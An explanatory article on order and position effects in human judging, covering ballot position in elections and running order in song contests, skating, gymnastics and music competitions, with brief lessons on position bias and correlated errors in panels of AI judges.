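# Ballot-order and judging-sequence effects in human panels, and their lessons for panels of AI judges

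## What is an order effect, and how can it be told from a difference in quality?

An order effect is a change in a verdict caused by the order in which people see or hear the options, rather than by the options themselves. Order effects occur among voters using printed ballots, music juries, sports judges, wine tasters and interviewers. Researchers have studied them for decades, partly because an unearned position in the order can decide an election or a medal. Language models now do some of the same judging, and they are also affected by order.

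Order effects can be large. In a 1984 experiment, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, handed people a card listing thirteen qualities a child might have and asked them to pick the three most desirable. Two thirds of the respondents saw the usual list, and one third saw it in reverse. Krosnick and Alwin compared the answers in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987). They found that 26.4% of respondents picked good manners when it was listed first, and 10.1% did when it was listed last. Honesty was picked by 65.7% when it was listed third and 48.4% when it was listed eleventh.

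### How judges meet the options

A voter can see all the names at once and go back up the list, while a judge at a piano competition hears the finalists one at a time and cannot hear an earlier one again. Krosnick and Alwin expected this kind of difference to affect which positions have an advantage. They argued that when options are printed on a card, people give the early ones more thought and use them as the standard for the rest, and someone who only wants an acceptable answer may stop at the first one that will do. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, they expected the last to get the most thought, because each new option interrupts thinking about the one before and only the last is followed by a pause. Their experiment tested only options shown on a card.

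Contests also differ in when judges give their marks. In step-by-step scoring, judges mark each option right after it appears. At New Wave, an international contest for young pop singers, each judge holds up a score card as soon as a song ends. In end-of-sequence scoring, judges mark everything after the last option has appeared. Eurovision juries do roughly this, ranking the whole field from best to worst. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, studied both contests. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, argues that the distinction matters because waiting until the end may burden judges' memory, so a mark could depend on how well a judge remembers a performance.

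An order effect can be a position effect, a carryover effect, or both. A position effect comes from an option's place in the order, such as first or last, and a carryover effect comes from whatever the judge assessed just before it. Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, calls them overall order bias and sequential order bias, and tests for each separately.

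Position effects usually take one of two forms. Primacy is an advantage for options that come early, as when a diner reads down a menu and orders the first dish that sounds good enough. Recency is an advantage for options that come late, as when a waiter recites six specials and the diner orders the sixth because they have forgotten the others.

Carryover can push a verdict away from the preceding one, which is called contrast, or towards it, which is called assimilation. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes an early experiment that showed contrast, in which college students gave the same mediocre essays clearly higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. An example of assimilation is a buyer who has just loved one flat and looks kindly on the next flat in the same building. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, sets out a common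 explanation for which effect occurs. A judge who thinks the two neighbours are similar looks for more similarities, which moves the marks together, while a judge who thinks they are different looks for differences, which moves the marks apart.

An AI judge is a language model that someone has asked to score, compare or rank answers, people or proposals. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) sorts this work into pointwise judging (one item at a time), pairwise judging (the better of two) and listwise judging (a whole list). To save money, people also put a batch of unrelated items into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, used batches of 25. A pair or a list is rather like a ballot, since all the text is there at once, while a batch is closer to a pile of exam scripts. Researchers call the position effect in AI judges "position bias", and it is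 easy to measure with pairs by swapping the two answers and asking again. The reversal rate is the share of pairs for which the judge then names a different winner. A panel, human or AI, is a group of judges whose separate verdicts are combined into one. The hope behind AI panels, as Kohli (2026) describes it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is that models from different companies will make different mistakes and that a majority vote will cancel them.

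### A simple model of a score

That hope is sound for some kinds of error and quite wrong for others. It helps to write a single mark as a sum:

score = quality + effect of place + effect of the previous item + the judge's own noise

Quality here means the mark the option would get from a typical judge if order had no effect. Noise is variation between judges' marks that has no shared cause. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference between noise and bias with two teams shooting at a target. One team's shots all land low and to the left, which is bias. The other team's shots scatter around the bullseye, which is noise. Averaging several judgements reduces noise but does not remove a bias the judges share.

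Averaging a panel's scores reduces the judges' independent noise but not an order effect they all share. Suppose nine judges each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging their scores cuts this by two thirds, to 1 point (3 divided by the square root of 9). If all nine hear the same order and each gives the last performer 2 extra points for performing last, that performer's average is also 2 points higher.

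Suppose singer A is worth 80 points and singer B 79, but B sings last and so can expect 81. If the noise follows the usual bell curve and nothing carries over from one song to the next, a single judge puts B ahead of A about 59% of the time. Nine judges do so about 76% of the time, and a hundred judges 99%. Adding judges makes the wrong result more likely because it averages out the noise, and only the noise gave A a chance of winning.

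The shared error can be avoided by giving each judge a separate random order. This is possible with recordings or written answers, but not with a single live performance. Each judge still adds 2 points to whoever comes last, but that performer usually differs between judges. With ten performers, this raises each one's average score by an expected 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for nine judges. A now beats B about 76% of the time with nine judges and about 99% with a hundred. Each judge is as biased as before, but separate orders turn the shared error into random scatter, which averaging reduces. Averaging reduces carryover in the same way, because each performer follows different people for different judges.

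This arithmetic makes two questionable assumptions. One is that the place effect is the same for everybody. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya cite experiments by Unkelbach and colleagues in which judges became more extreme as a series went on, so that a good performance scored higher at the end than at the beginning and a poor one scored lower. In that case, the value of a late place depends on the performer, so no single number can describe it. Separate random orders still help, because they give every performer the same mix of places on average.

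The other assumption, that the judges' noise is independent, is plainly false for AI panels. Kohli had nine models from seven model families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the models' errors. A standard formula for the effective number of judges, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), gives about 2.2. If the noise in the nine-judge example had the same correlation, its standard deviation would fall from 3 points to about 2, not to 1. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's models were choosing labels, not giving marks. Separate orders would not fix this correlation, since they break up only the errors that judges share because of order.

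### Why the order has to be random

In real contests, we can observe only the sum of the four terms on the right-hand side, not each term separately. If gymnasts who go last get higher marks, going last may itself raise marks, or the last gymnasts may be better, and we can't tell which from the marks alone.

The last gymnasts to compete are often better than the earlier ones. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) notes that gymnastics coaches order their teams by talent, with the best performer last. In figure skating, scores from the opening round set the order for the next, and the leaders skate last (Slate, 2012). In elections, the stronger candidates may come first, because parties may give the top places on the ballot to popular candidates. Blom Hansen and colleagues (2014) had to rule this out before they could attribute a Danish candidate's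 votes to ballot position. When merit or seeding sets the order, a larger sample measures the combined effect of quality and position more precisely but does not separate the two.

Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) point out in *Alphabet Soup* that when a ballot lists candidates by seniority or past results, voters can infer something about the first candidate's rank or strength from their position. A voter who favours the top name on such a ballot may be using this information sensibly rather than being swayed by layout.

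Alphabetical ballots also make it hard to separate an order effect from a difference in quality, even though the order looks neutral. Surnames correlate with ethnicity and family background, which can themselves affect votes. The same people also come first every time, so a candidate called Aaron may owe today's advantage as an incumbent to a good place on an earlier ballot. And because Aaron is never listed last, we can't compare Aaron's share of the vote at the top of the ballot with the share at the bottom.

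A random draw breaks the link between quality and position. Over many draws, strong and weak options land in each position equally often, so the difference between two positions' average marks reflects order rather than quality. Economists and political scientists call this a natural experiment, because people who draw lots for fairness also randomize the order, as a researcher would. The opening performer follows nobody, so Antipov and Pokryshevskaya repeated their New Wave analysis without the openers to check that they were not just measuring the effect of going first.

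The best-known case is California, where state law sets the procedure for randomizing ballot order. Ho and Imai (2008) describe it in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. Officials put the letters of the alphabet into identical opaque capsules, shake the container and draw the letters one at a time. The order drawn serves as the alphabet for that election, so Campbell comes before Carlson if M is drawn before R. The experiment is imperfect because the state draws only once per election and then shifts the names by one place from district to district, so a candidate who does well where listed first may simply be popular in those districts. Ho and Imai dealt with this by looking for patterns across 473 candidates in 80 races.

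It also helps to check that an order was random, even when the rules require it. Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, used only apparatus finals, where the rules call for drawing lots. Across 180 finals, they compared each gymnast's qualifying rank with their place in the performing order. The average correlation was 0.00, whereas it would have been −1 if the gymnasts had always performed from worst qualifier to best. Rotthoff had written that the best performed last in the 2009 world championship finals, but the same check showed that they had not.

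This care matters even more for carryover. When the order follows ability, neighbours are similar, so their marks will rise and fall together even if earlier marks don't influence the judges. This may explain the assimilation that Damisch and colleagues found in the 2004 Olympic gymnastics scores, where the order was not random. Joustra and colleagues looked for the same pattern in randomly ordered finals and did not find it. Kramer encountered a similar problem in Olympic diving, even though a computer draws the order there. Divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower, so high marks cluster together, as do low marks. Across whole events, each judge's marks therefore rose and fell with that judge's previous mark, which looked like assimilation. When Kramer analysed each round separately, the marks showed contrast, the opposite of assimilation.

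In a live contest, a random draw can show that order changed the marks, but not whether it changed the judging or the performances. Later singers can watch the earlier ones and may try harder, as Antipov and Pokryshevskaya concede, and a gymnast who goes late knows what score will win. By the strict definition, a better performance is not an order effect, because the option itself has changed. This is less of a problem with ballots. Ho and Imai think it unlikely that candidates campaign harder in districts where they have a bad ballot place, because California draws its random alphabet only after nearly all the candidates are certain.

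### An equal chance, or a result that does not depend on place

Researchers need random orders to measure the effect. Organisers use them to be fair, but a random order is fair only in giving every performer the same chance of a good place. As Bruine de Bruin remarks, randomising does not reduce order effects. In the earlier example, there are ten performers and the last to sing gets a 2-point bonus. If the organisers draw one order for all the judges, each singer has a one-in-ten chance of singing last, and so an expected bonus of 0.2 points. After the draw, one singer has 2 extra points and the other nine have none, however many judges sit on the panel.

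A stronger requirement is that the same option should win whatever the order. In the example, giving each judge a separate order comes close to meeting it. So does rotation, which uses several orders at once so that each option holds each place equally often. A Williams design does this and also makes each option follow every other option equally often.

In law, too, a remedy can meet one of the two aims without meeting the other. In 1975 the California Supreme Court struck down ballots that listed incumbents first, as well as alphabetical ballots, ruling that they denied candidates equal protection. A lottery resolves that objection because no candidate is entitled to the top place. But it doesn't help a candidate who draws a low place and loses by fewer votes than the top place adds.

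Joustra and colleagues give the example of the balance beam final at the 2012 Olympics, where Catalina Ponor of Romania and Aly Raisman of the United States tied on points for the bronze medal. Raisman won the tie-break, which used the execution score, the more subjective part of the mark. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last. In the researchers' full data set, women who performed later in a final received higher execution scores on average. One result cannot show that the order decided the medal, but a fair draw would not have prevented that.

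## How much is the first place on a ballot worth?

When officials draw the order of names by lot, being listed first on an American ballot usually adds one to three percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote. It adds almost nothing in a race for president or mayor, where most voters arrive with a candidate in mind. It can add about four points in a race for a little-known office such as school superintendent, and it seems to have added more in some Texas primaries.

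### Statewide races in California and Texas

Ho and Imai studied races for offices such as governor, senator and state treasurer between 1978 and 2002. Ballot order changes between districts, so they could compare a candidate's average vote share where that candidate was listed first with the candidate's average everywhere else. The table gives the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points. For primaries, vote share means the share of the party's own vote.

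| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Peace and Freedom | 0.28 | 6.31 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Democrats and Republicans got no detectable gain from being listed first in general elections, but the standard errors are about half a percentage point, so a true gain of up to one point is still possible. The minor parties' gains were small in percentage points but large relative to their share of the vote. John Hagelin won about 0.1% of California's vote for president in 2000, and being listed first gained him about 0.06 points.

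Party labels don't help voters choose in a primary, because every candidate on a Democratic ballot has the same one. In primaries everyone gained from being listed first, and major-party candidates typically gained one to three points. A few gained far more. In the 1998 Republican primary for lieutenant governor, being listed first was worth about 9 points to the runner-up, Richard Mountjoy, who lost by 10. Candidates for nonpartisan office gained even in general elections, but the only such office in the data was the state's superintendent of education, so it is unclear whether the missing labels or the obscurity of the job explains the gain.

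Krosnick, Miller and Tichy had earlier estimated a much larger effect. They calculated that George W. Bush's share of the California vote in 2000 was more than 9 points higher where he was first on the ballot than where he was last. Ho and Imai traced this to the state's single draw. By chance, the districts where Bush came first also had more registered Republicans. Republican registration, recorded before anyone saw a ballot, fell from one ballot position to the next almost exactly as Bush's vote did. When Ho and Imai compared first position with all six others, which uses data from every district, the gain shrank to about one point, well within what chance could produce. The earlier researchers had also tested each of seven candidates separately. At the 10% significance level they used, seven independent tests have a 52% chance of producing at least one false positive. MIT Election Lab's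 overview *Ballot Order Effects*, updated in October 2026, still lists the Bush figure without the objection.

In Texas, each county draws its own ballot order for the primaries, which avoids the problem of the single draw. Darren Grant's *The Ballot Order Effect Is Huge* (2017) uses the state's 2014 primaries and runoffs and reports larger effects than those found in California. In low-profile races, moving from last place to first added nearly ten percentage points. Part of the difference may arise because Grant compared first place with last, while Ho and Imai compared it with the average of all the other positions.

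Grant also found signs that someone had manipulated some of the draws. This can inflate the estimate, because a popular local candidate whom an official puts first would have won many of those votes anyway. Ho and Imai had checked 23 of California's random alphabets for this kind of interference by testing whether pairs of letters tended to keep the same relative positions, and found no more regularity than chance would produce.

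Their zero estimates for the major parties may not hold everywhere. MIT Election Lab cites a later study by Grant that used nearly five decades of Wyoming elections to examine laws giving the top place to the party that won a previous election. Grant estimated that the favoured candidates gained at least two points. Such a law puts the same party first in race after race, which may have more influence than a lottery that shuffles the parties each time.

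### From votes to victories

A gain in votes matters mainly if it changes who wins. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) measured this directly, using California's elections for city councils, school boards and community college boards from 1995 to 2008. All voters in each race saw the same order, so Meredith and Salant couldn't compare a candidate's results in different ballot positions and instead counted the winners from each position. In the 523 races where five candidates competed for two seats, each position should have produced a winner 40% of the time, or about 209 winners, if order had no effect. From the top of the ballot to the bottom, the positions produced 247, 213, 200, 174 and 212 winners.

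Over all 7,846 races, first-listed candidates won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected by chance. Being listed first therefore won them roughly one in ten of the races they would otherwise have lost. Most of these extra wins would otherwise have gone to candidates in the middle of the ballot, who won 2.5 percentage points less often than expected. Even in races with only two candidates, the first-listed one won 53.1% of the time. Candidates who won from first place were also more likely to lose their next election, as we would expect if being listed first had helped some weaker candidates win.

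Freeder and colleagues later measured both vote shares and wins in 29,076 local elections from 1995 to 2021. First-listed candidates averaged 33% of the vote, and all others averaged 22.9%. Most of this gap arises because a larger proportion of first-listed candidates are in small races, where average vote shares are higher regardless of ballot position. Half of the candidates in a two-person race are listed first, compared with a tenth of those in a ten-person race. Among races with the same number of candidates, being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to their chance of winning.

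A small gain in votes can decide many elections when the races are close. Suppose that in a race between two candidates, A and B, moving from second place to first adds 2 percentage points to a candidate's share. Compared with a ballot on which order had no effect, the first name gains 1 point and the second loses 1. If voters would otherwise split 53–47 in A's favour, A wins 54–46 when listed first and 52–48 when listed second. If they would otherwise split 50.6–49.4, B wins with 50.4% when listed first. An effect of this size can change the winner only when the stronger candidate's share would otherwise be below 51%.

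The number of such races depends on how close elections are. Suppose the stronger candidate's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 70%. One race in twenty is then close enough, and in half of those the draw lists the weaker candidate first, so order changes the winner in one race in forty. First-listed candidates therefore win 52.5% of the time and second-listed candidates 47.5%. A 2-point gain in votes produces a 5-point gap in the chance of winning. If the range is 50% to 60% instead, the gap is 10 points. Being listed first doesn't help a hopeless candidate win, which fits Meredith and Salant's finding that first place did more for the better candidates.

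Counting every race in which the gain from first place exceeds the winner's margin can overstate how many races ballot order decided, because the winner may not have been listed first. In a study of Australian elections by King and Leigh, cited by Meredith and Salant, the estimated gain exceeded the margin in 40 of 595 races, but the winner was first on the ballot in only 5 of those 40. The same caution applies to Ho and Imai's count of 7 primaries out of 59 in which the effect may have exceeded the margin, since these were races where a fixed order could have changed the result. For instance, the runner-up in the 2002 Democratic primary for California's Secretary of State might have won if listed first in every district.

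### Which offices, and which candidates?

The gain from being listed first varies widely by office. In *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, Firoozi and Carney (2025) found an average gain of 1.51 points across 23,000 Californian local races from 1996 to 2023. The gain was close to zero for mayors but reached about 4 points for public finance officers and school superintendents. They also used Google searches to measure public interest in each office. The predicted gain was 2.3 points for the least-searched office and slightly below zero for the most-searched.

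Some earlier results seem to contradict this, but they cover a narrow range of offices. Meredith and Salant found much the same advantage in city council races as in school board races, but many voters know about equally little about the two. Ho and Imai saw no clear link with the prominence of the office in general elections, but every office in their data was statewide.

The evidence that election timing matters is weaker. Freeder and colleagues expected first place to matter more when a local race shares the ballot with a presidential one, because many people who turn out to vote for president know little about the school board. Being listed first added 1.5 points in presidential years and 1.1 points in elections held separately from national ones, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

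Their main finding is that first place helped non-white candidates more than white ones. Among candidates who were not incumbents, it was worth 1.9 points to non-white candidates and 1.2 points to white ones. They inferred race from names, which are often all that voters have to go on too. Their explanation is that first place brings attention, which most helps candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook. In the most Republican counties, the gain was about 3 points for non-white candidates and 1 point for white candidates, while in the most Democratic counties there was hardly any difference. First place raised the chance of winning by almost nine points for a non-white woman and by under two and a half points for a white man.

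Non-white candidates depend more on the lottery because they gain more from being listed first, and most of them will not be first. Firoozi and Carney also found larger gains for Hispanic candidates and for women. Freeder and colleagues drew on the same archive of election results, but the overall difference they found between men and women was too small to distinguish from chance.

### A Danish test

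Danish local and regional elections are an unpromising place to look for an order effect. They use proportional representation, the ballot shows the parties, and voters with no favourite candidate can vote for a party instead. Parties also choose the order of their own lists. But after they submit those lists, an election board decides whether to split the names into columns. If it does, a candidate from the middle of a list ends up at the top of the second column.

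In *Ballot Position and Election Results*, Blom-Hansen, Elklit and colleagues (2014) compared 10,207 candidates in the 2013 elections, treating the top place in the ballot's second column as random. Sex and having a foreign name helped predict who headed the first column, where the parties had chosen the candidate, but neither predicted who headed the second. Heading the second column added 3.7 percentage points to a candidate's share of the personal votes cast within the party, where the average share was 11%.

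That is a share of one party's votes, so it is not comparable with the Californian gains. The 3.7-point estimate is probably also somewhat too high, because it does not adjust for the length of the list. If a party has only four candidates and the ballot has two columns, the third candidate heads the second column but would get a large share anyway because the list is so short. When Blom-Hansen and colleagues adjusted for list length in their main analysis, which used the logarithm of vote shares, the effect shrank but remained clear. It was stronger in regional elections than in municipal ones, which agrees with the American pattern because voters generally know less about regional candidates.

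### Why does the top name gain?

Most researchers start from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. In Ho and Imai's version, considering each further name takes a voter some effort, and the voter stops when reading on no longer seems worthwhile. Order should therefore matter more when there are many names and little information about them. It does, but almost any explanation based on ignorance or boredom predicts the same pattern.

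Meredith and Salant used races for several seats as a sharper test of satisficing. A satisficer with three votes cannot run out of them before reaching the third name, so the first two names should do equally well and wins should drop after the third. Neither prediction held. In 462 races with six candidates for three seats, the first name won 284 times, the second 218, the third 220 and the fourth 204. The test assumes that voters know how many votes they have, and the researchers found some evidence that they do.

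Yet some voters seem to be looking for an acceptable name. Californian ballots print each candidate's occupation, and Firoozi and Carney found that first place was worth about three times as much to incumbents as to other candidates. In races without an incumbent, it was worth two to four times as much to people with relevant experience, such as teachers running for a school board, as to people without it. Job titles such as "lawyer" or "retired" brought much smaller gains. These results need not conflict with Meredith and Salant's, since both could arise if voters search down the list for one well-qualified person and then fill their remaining votes in some other way.

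Another possibility is that some voters do not read the names at all. Where voters have to number the candidates, a few write 1, 2, 3 down the page, which Australians call the donkey vote. King and Leigh put the gain from first place in elections to Australia's House of Representatives at about one percentage point. Donkey voters help whoever is listed first, so the gain should be about the same for a teacher as for a lawyer. In California the gain differs between the two, so donkey voting can explain at most part of the effect there.

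Ranked ballots offer a more direct test, because they also record a voter's choices after the first. Atsusaka's *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* distinguishes choosing a candidate because of their place on the ballot from "pattern ranking", in which a voter fills in the grid of names and ranks as a geometric shape. It illustrates its methods with ranked-choice elections from 2022. If people number straight down, complete rankings that match the printed order should be unusually common on every version of the ballot. People who stop at the first acceptable name would favour the top candidate without copying the rest of the list.

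On lists of five or more names, Firoozi and Carney found a bonus for the last name about half as large as the bonus for the first. Voters who stop reading early or number straight down the list cannot produce a last-place bonus. The evidence for one is mixed, however. Ho and Imai found little sign of it in statewide races, while Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen found that last-listed candidates gained votes as often as first-listed ones in the 1998 general election, according to MIT Election Lab's summary.

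Perhaps people do not read ballots from top to bottom. Blom-Hansen and colleagues tracked the eyes of 18 students as they looked at Danish ballots and lists of names, and found that their gaze wandered almost at random. They think the physical top of a column may matter because people associate "up" with "good". Such a small laboratory study is weak evidence for this idea, which also would not explain why the bottom name sometimes gains.

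A voter might also take first place as a sign of official approval. PoliSciData's *Unpacking Ballot Order Effects* calls this implied endorsement and proposes an experiment to isolate it. The idea is most plausible where the law puts incumbents or the winning party first. California uses a public draw, so a voter who knows about it has no reason to see first place as an endorsement. The effect persists there, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, since many voters have presumably never heard of the draw. A better test would be to tell a randomly chosen half of voters, just before they vote, that the order came from a draw. This should shrink the advantage of first place if voters were reading it as an endorsement, but make no difference if they were saving effort.

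There is good evidence that some voters treat the order of names as a clue to each candidate's party, rather than giving meaning to first place itself. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) studied elections for North Carolina's higher courts. For years these ballots showed party labels in the presidential race but not in the judicial races further down. A loyal Republican who saw the Republican listed first for president might assume that the first judge was a Republican too. When the order of the parties flipped between the two races, that voter would choose the wrong judge.

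This may have happened on a large scale in North Carolina in 2016. The ballot listed Donald Trump first in the presidential race, followed by Hillary Clinton. The race for a state Supreme Court seat had no party labels, and its candidates were listed alphabetically starting from H, a letter drawn at random. That put the Democrats' candidate, Michael Morgan, ahead of the Republican incumbent, Robert Edmunds. Morgan carried 76 of the state's 100 counties, including 52 of the 76 that Trump carried. The same ballot had five Court of Appeals races with party labels, and the Republican in each won at least 87% of Trump's counties.

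A result from one race could have many explanations, so Arlotto and colleagues compared 13 judicial races without party labels, in 6 of which the order had flipped. In a July 2026 revision, they estimate that the flip led 12.0% of Democratic partisan voters and 15.4% of Republican ones to vote for the other party's candidate, with standard errors of about 4 points. In 17 races with labels, the flip had no effect. That comparison is convincing, but the percentages are less certain because they rest on only 13 races and on extending the trend to an imaginary precinct where everyone supports the same party.

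The researchers needed that imaginary precinct because in a real one with evenly matched parties, the mistaken votes of misled Democrats and Republicans roughly cancel out. An analysis of the average change in vote share there would show no order effect, even if about one partisan voter in seven had picked the wrong judge.

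## Do performers who appear later get higher marks?

Performers who appear late usually get higher marks, whereas on a ballot the first name has the advantage. In song contests that draw the running order by lot, a singer near the end can expect to finish about two or three places higher than an equally good singer near the start. The gain seems smaller in women's gymnastics, and researchers have found hardly any sign of it in men's finals.

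### Figure skating

Bruine de Bruin found that average marks at the World and European Figure Skating Championships rose steadily the later a skater performed. Judges there mark each skater right after the routine, and a draw sets the order of the first round. The data came from early rounds held between 1994 and 2000, according to ESCToday's *American study best way to come first is to go last*. Joustra and colleagues cite a follow-up with more data that confirmed the rise.

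The follow-up also covered the second round, in which the skaters with the best first-round scores go last. Skaters drawn to perform late in the first round got better marks in both rounds. Going late probably raised their first-round scores, which earned them a late place in the second round, and that may have raised their marks again.

Judges may also take a late starting slot in the second round as a sign that a skater is good. Courty's *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* tests whether first-round results influence second-round marks, using a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose the top six skaters from the first round skate last in the second, as a group. The sixth-placed skater is usually hardly better than the seventh, so over many competitions the two should get nearly the same second-round marks. If the sixth-placed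 skaters do clearly better, the grouping is probably the cause, not ability.

Courty found that judges rely on first-round scores despite instructions not to. This distorted the rankings most when the order only roughly indicated the first-round result. For example, an order might reveal a skater's group but not their exact rank, which can make two nearly equal skaters seem to belong to different classes. The first round already counts towards the final ranking, so judges who let it affect their second-round marks give it too much weight.

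### Do judges simply forget the early performers?

Bruine de Bruin could use the Eurovision Song Contest to test whether late songs gain because judges forget the early ones, since its scoring changed. *Compete last, finish first* (Marris, 2005) reports that judges handed in all their marks at the end until 1975, when the organisers switched to having each song marked as soon as it ended. Under both systems, marks rose in a similar way the later a song appeared. If forgetting were the only cause, the switch should have removed the gain. Forgetting should also have helped the opening songs, because people who try to recall a list usually remember the first few items well, along with the last few.

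Bruine de Bruin suggests that judges form their impressions song by song, no matter when they hand in their marks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two scoring systems applied in different years, with different songs and juries. Forgetting might have caused the rise under one system and something else might have caused it under the other, although a single cause is the simpler explanation.

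The rise in average marks is stronger evidence than this study's best-known figure, because the averages are based on every song. ESCToday reports that the last act had a 13% chance of winning Eurovision and the first act 6%. Over the 47 contests from 1957 to 2003, that is about six winners against three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Gymnastics

Sports Illustrated's *A Gymnastics Critic Says the Later You Perform the Better You Score* (1984) describes the work of Scheer, a former college gymnast who judged at the US Olympic trials. In 1977 Scheer and a colleague, Ansorge, used videotape of a women's regional college meet to measure order bias, and the results supported their earlier findings of an advantage for later performers. College coaches often save their best gymnast for last, so judges who have worked at many team meets may have learned to expect more from late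 performers.

When the order is random, judges have no good reason to expect later performers to be better. Yet in the randomly ordered finals that Joustra and colleagues studied, each later place added 0.044 standard deviations to a woman's execution score, or about 0.3 standard deviations between the first gymnast and the eighth. In points, that is 0.01 to 0.03 per place. On the floor exercise in 2017, the gold medallist finished 0.35 points ahead of the bronze medallist on average, so performing three or four places later added the equivalent of about a tenth of that gap. Scores rose gradually through the order, with no separate jump or drop for the first or last gymnast.

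For men, each later place added only 0.006 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Joustra and colleagues suggest that women's marks depend more on the judges' taste. A woman can lose up to one point on the beam and two on the floor for a lack of artistry, including poor timing with the music, while men perform their floor routines without music. But the sexes may not differ at all. The gap between the two slopes is 0.038, with a standard error of about 0.023, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If artistry is the reason, the effect should also be stronger on beam and floor than on vault, but the study pooled the four women's apparatus, so its estimates cannot test this.

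Later results support the finding for men. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, examined 580 appearances in men's finals between 2013 and 2024, some of which were also in the earlier data. Starting place was not clearly related to final rank or to winning a medal on any of the six apparatus. When they split each final into halves, the one exception was the pommel horse, where gymnasts in the second half won 23 medals and those in the first half won 13. With six comparisons, though, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will look significant by luck. On the rings, the first half won 22 medals and the second half 14, and across all six apparatus the first half led by 112 to 106.

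Rotthoff studied two world championships and reached opposite conclusions. In the 2009 data, scores rose over the competition, but only gymnasts in the first session of the day, about a quarter of the total, were at a disadvantage. Performing later made no difference after that session. Rotthoff's *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (2020) used 1,239 routines from the 2013 championships. Later gymnasts again received higher execution scores, but the advantage disappeared once Rotthoff accounted for the difficulty of their routines.

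The later gymnasts in 2013 seem to have attempted harder routines, perhaps because they were better gymnasts. Rotthoff describes the starting places as random, but Joustra and colleagues object that coaches can still influence the order in a qualifying round. In the finals they studied, where the order was random, difficulty scores were unrelated to starting place, so harder routines cannot explain why women who performed later in those finals got higher execution scores.

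A gymnast's mark may also depend on the previous gymnast's score, which is a separate question from whether performing later helps. Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, reported that marks at the 2004 Olympics were pulled toward the previous gymnast's score, though the order was not random. According to Slate, the effect was up to 0.2 points, which would be large in a sport where Jordyn Wieber won a world all-around title by 0.033.

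In the randomly ordered finals that Joustra and colleagues studied, a gymnast's mark was 0.013 standard deviations lower if the previous gymnast had scored one standard deviation above average. Their data make a rise of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. Rotthoff found no effect of the previous performer at either championship.

Judges in other settings do react to the previous performance. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) gave people a supposedly unrelated task that led them to look for either similarities or differences, then asked them to play a teacher grading two students. Looking for similarities tended to pull the second grade towards the first, while looking for differences tended to push it away. Across three experiments, the pull was stronger than the push. In Olympic diving, however, Kramer found a push away from the previous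 performance. The average effect in gymnastics could therefore be zero because some judges are pulled and others are pushed, or because a detailed list of deductions leaves little room for either effect.

### The Queen Elisabeth Competition

The finals of this Belgian music competition are well suited to testing for an order effect, because the order is random and the jury consists of leading musicians. *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) describes the piano version, which about 85 pianists enter. The organisers draw one order before the competition starts and keep it for every round. Two of the twelve finalists play each evening.

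Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that final rank depended on the day a musician played, especially in the piano contests. Musicians who appeared first were less likely to finish near the top, and those who played on the fifth day were more likely. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, studied the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 and found better average ranks for musicians who played later in the week and for those who played later on a given day.

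Part of this effect may be specific to the competition. Finalists have a week to learn a concerto written for the occasion, which is also new to the jury. By the last evening, the jury has heard it ten times. This growing familiarity could explain why pianists later in the week do better, but not why the second pianist on an evening tends to beat the first, since familiarity should help the next evening's opener even more.

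The effect of playing order in the final might be larger than it appears. If an early place also hurts pianists in the earlier rounds, those who reach the final despite an early place will tend to be a little better than the other finalists, which would hide some of their disadvantage. This is probably a small problem, since Ginsburgh's tests showed no relation between the drawn order and the finalists' quality.

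Because the draw affects rank but not talent, it can also help show whether a high rank improves a pianist's career. Comparing the careers of high- and low-ranked pianists can't show this, since the best pianists both rank higher and have better careers. *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2002) instead used the draw as an instrumental variable, something random that changes the supposed cause (rank) without otherwise affecting the outcome (career). Suppose that pianists who had to open the final go on to make fewer recordings than equally talented rivals. Talent can't explain the difference, so their lower rank is probably the reason.

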